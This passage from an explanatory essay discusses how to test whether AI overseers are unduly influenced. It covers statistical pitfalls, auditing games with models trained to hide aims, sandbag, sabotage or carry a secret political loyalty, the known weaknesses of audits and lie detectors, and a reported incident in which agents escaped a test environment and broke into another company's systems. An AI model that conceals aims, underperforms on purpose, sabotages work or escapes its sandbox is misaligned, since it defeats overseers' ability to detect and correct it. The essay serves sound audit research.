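Suppose an overseer approves none of 300 harmful requests. If its true approval rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a 1% rate is still barely plausible. In general, zero events in n independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Two of the models in Cahyono's experiment accepted visibly faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% even if the 45 cases were independent.

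### Why a thousand reruns are not a thousand cases

Rerunning one case a thousand times gives a precise approval rate for that case but almost no information about others. Treating the reruns as separate cases is an error called pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as counting observations as independent when they are not.

If an experimenter makes n decisions in total, with m reruns of each case, the decisions are worth about as much as

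n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between reruns of the same case. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Rerunning 50 cases 20 times each gives 1,000 decisions but an effective sample of only 95. Rerunning them 1,000 times each gives 50,000 decisions and an effective sample of 100. Deciding 1,000 different cases once each would give the full 1,000.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* applies this formula to the AI auditor that found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each medical model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the effective sample size was 24. The interval for the auditor's success rate is therefore 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 88% to 99%.

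### Can auditors find an aim that somebody planted?

Even a very large experiment can miss an influence if its method is unsuitable, or if the overseer recognises the test and behaves differently. Laboratories check their methods with positive controls, which are samples that should test positive. Planted faults serve as positive controls for overseers. To test the investigators, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether auditors who don't know the aim can find it.

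In 2025, Anthropic had four teams examine a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the aim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team had such limited access, and it may have been less skilled.

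People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one investigator working alone succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many raised this to 42%. The researchers had used the exercise while developing the investigators, so these figures may overstate the investigators' ability.

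*AuditBench* broadened the test to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second model to write many pieces of raw text for the examined model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% and required no access to the examined model's internals. Another tool altered those internals to make the model more honest, but it lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the model reported faults it didn't have.

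Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which another team had secretly trained to underperform in tests. The other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and flagging all three harmless models. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, still below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Experiments on influence likewise need negative controls, cases with no influence to find.

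Results were better when the planted behaviour was easier to see. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all three and cleared two harmless models. The assistant's report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others. Similarly, an average effect near zero can hide rare but serious influence.

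A narrower aim can be much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that simple questioning techniques never exposed a model's planted loyalty to a politician when the auditors didn't know who the politician was, and rarely exposed it when they did.

### Do planted aims resemble unplanned ones?

Aims planted in a model through training may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. *AuditBench* warns that planting an aim this way changes a small, interpretable part of the model, whereas an accidental aim may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform does not need to reason about doing so, which removes a clue that auditors could have used.

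The training method also affects the result. In *AuditBench*, success averaged 51% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It averaged 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training can damage a model in ways that mislead auditors. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one tool for reading a model's internals worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so a good tool can look useless when it is tested on a badly made control.

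A null result is weak evidence if the method also fails to find a planted aim. Finding the planted aim shows only that the method can detect aims of that kind and strength. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, lie detectors trained on a model's internal activations separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly for the type of lie they were trained on (an AUROC of 0.99). For other types, the average AUROC was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

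These exercises test how well investigators find hidden aims, but not how well they measure influence. A more direct control would be an agent whose memos raise an overseer's approval rate by a known amount, say five percentage points. Investigators would test this agent and another whose memos have no effect, without being told either agent's effect. If they could not tell the two apart, their failure to find influence elsewhere would be only weak evidence that there was none.

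### Who controls what the experiments need?

| Experiment | What it needs | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a decision with a different or shortened memo | The full transcript, instructions and settings, any files the overseer could open, and the same model version | The company using the agent has the logs and files; the developer decides how long old versions remain available |
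| Replaying the same random draws | The sampling software and its saved random numbers | Whoever runs the model's servers |
| Erasing a direction inside a model | Weights and activations | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Hiding authorship or randomising who sees an AI's advice | Permission to change what real overseers see | The organisation responsible for the reviews |
| Measuring how approvals shape the next model | Training data and the means to train a second version | The developer |

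An outsider doesn't need all of this for every question. Goyal and colleagues varied auditors' access, data and computing power separately. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Influence is also a difference between two averages, so outsiders can probably measure it without seeing inside the overseer if they have enough cases and permission to rerun them.

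Access matters much more if the developer might tamper with the evidence. In another test, the simulated developer sometimes gave auditors a model's answer to a different question from the one they had asked. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however much data they had. Seeing the model's internal activations made the substitutions easier to detect.

The developer usually decides how much access an outsider gets, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but does not define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days instead of weeks, and often can only query the model. Two organisations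 had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report only a narrow class of incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun its decisions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, proposes audit requirements.

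Developers have promised more than the law requires. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an independent evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Leaders of frontier AI companies also committed that month to embedded evaluation, which gives outsiders access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

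On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Anyone who wants to rerun a retired overseer or randomise live reviews still has to negotiate for access.

### Who checks the experimenters?

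The experimenters are overseers too, and the companies they study may influence them. Carpenter, writing about regulatory capture for ProMarket, doubts that any existing institution is well placed to measure it. Courts are poorly suited to measuring it, and most economists lack the broader training needed. Inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, have suitable powers but may be too busy. Universities depend on money from governments and corporations, which can make their researchers less independent.

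Organisations that evaluate AI have similar problems. Koivula and Tlaie note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many are small and may depend on fees from the companies they assess. Their staff may own shares in those companies or later work for them, much as patent examiners join the law firms whose applications they judged. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their payment not to depend on their findings. Under those conditions, a company could still choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's polluting plants once did.

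Companies also test their own methods. In the sabotage exercise, Anthropic trained the models and supplied the automated assistant, and the human auditor was one of the paper's authors. The auditor did not know which models were saboteurs, but Anthropic had decided how hard they would be to catch. *AuditBench* used one language model to investigate and another to decide whether the first model's guesses were right. Such a grader can have the same biases as any other AI overseer, including leniency towards models from its own family.

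Preregistration, which means fixing the hypotheses and scoring rules before collecting data, makes it harder to discard unwelcome results. The researchers who tested the medical auditor set their rules in advance and expected at most 10% of its reported problems to fail their check. When 60% failed, they had to report it, even though a later analysis suggested that most of the problems that failed were real but small irregularities. However, their plan was in a private repository, so outsiders could not confirm when they had written it.

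A team that expects to find influence and a team that expects none could also agree on the cases, the comparison memo and the smallest effect that matters, and then each run the experiment. This helps less if both teams rely on the same company for money or access.

The experimenters can also measure influence without an AI judge. Each approval or refusal is recorded, so a simple program can count how often the memo changed the decision. Deciding whether the influence was undue is harder to automate, unless something like a software test or a second pollution reading can show which decisions were right.
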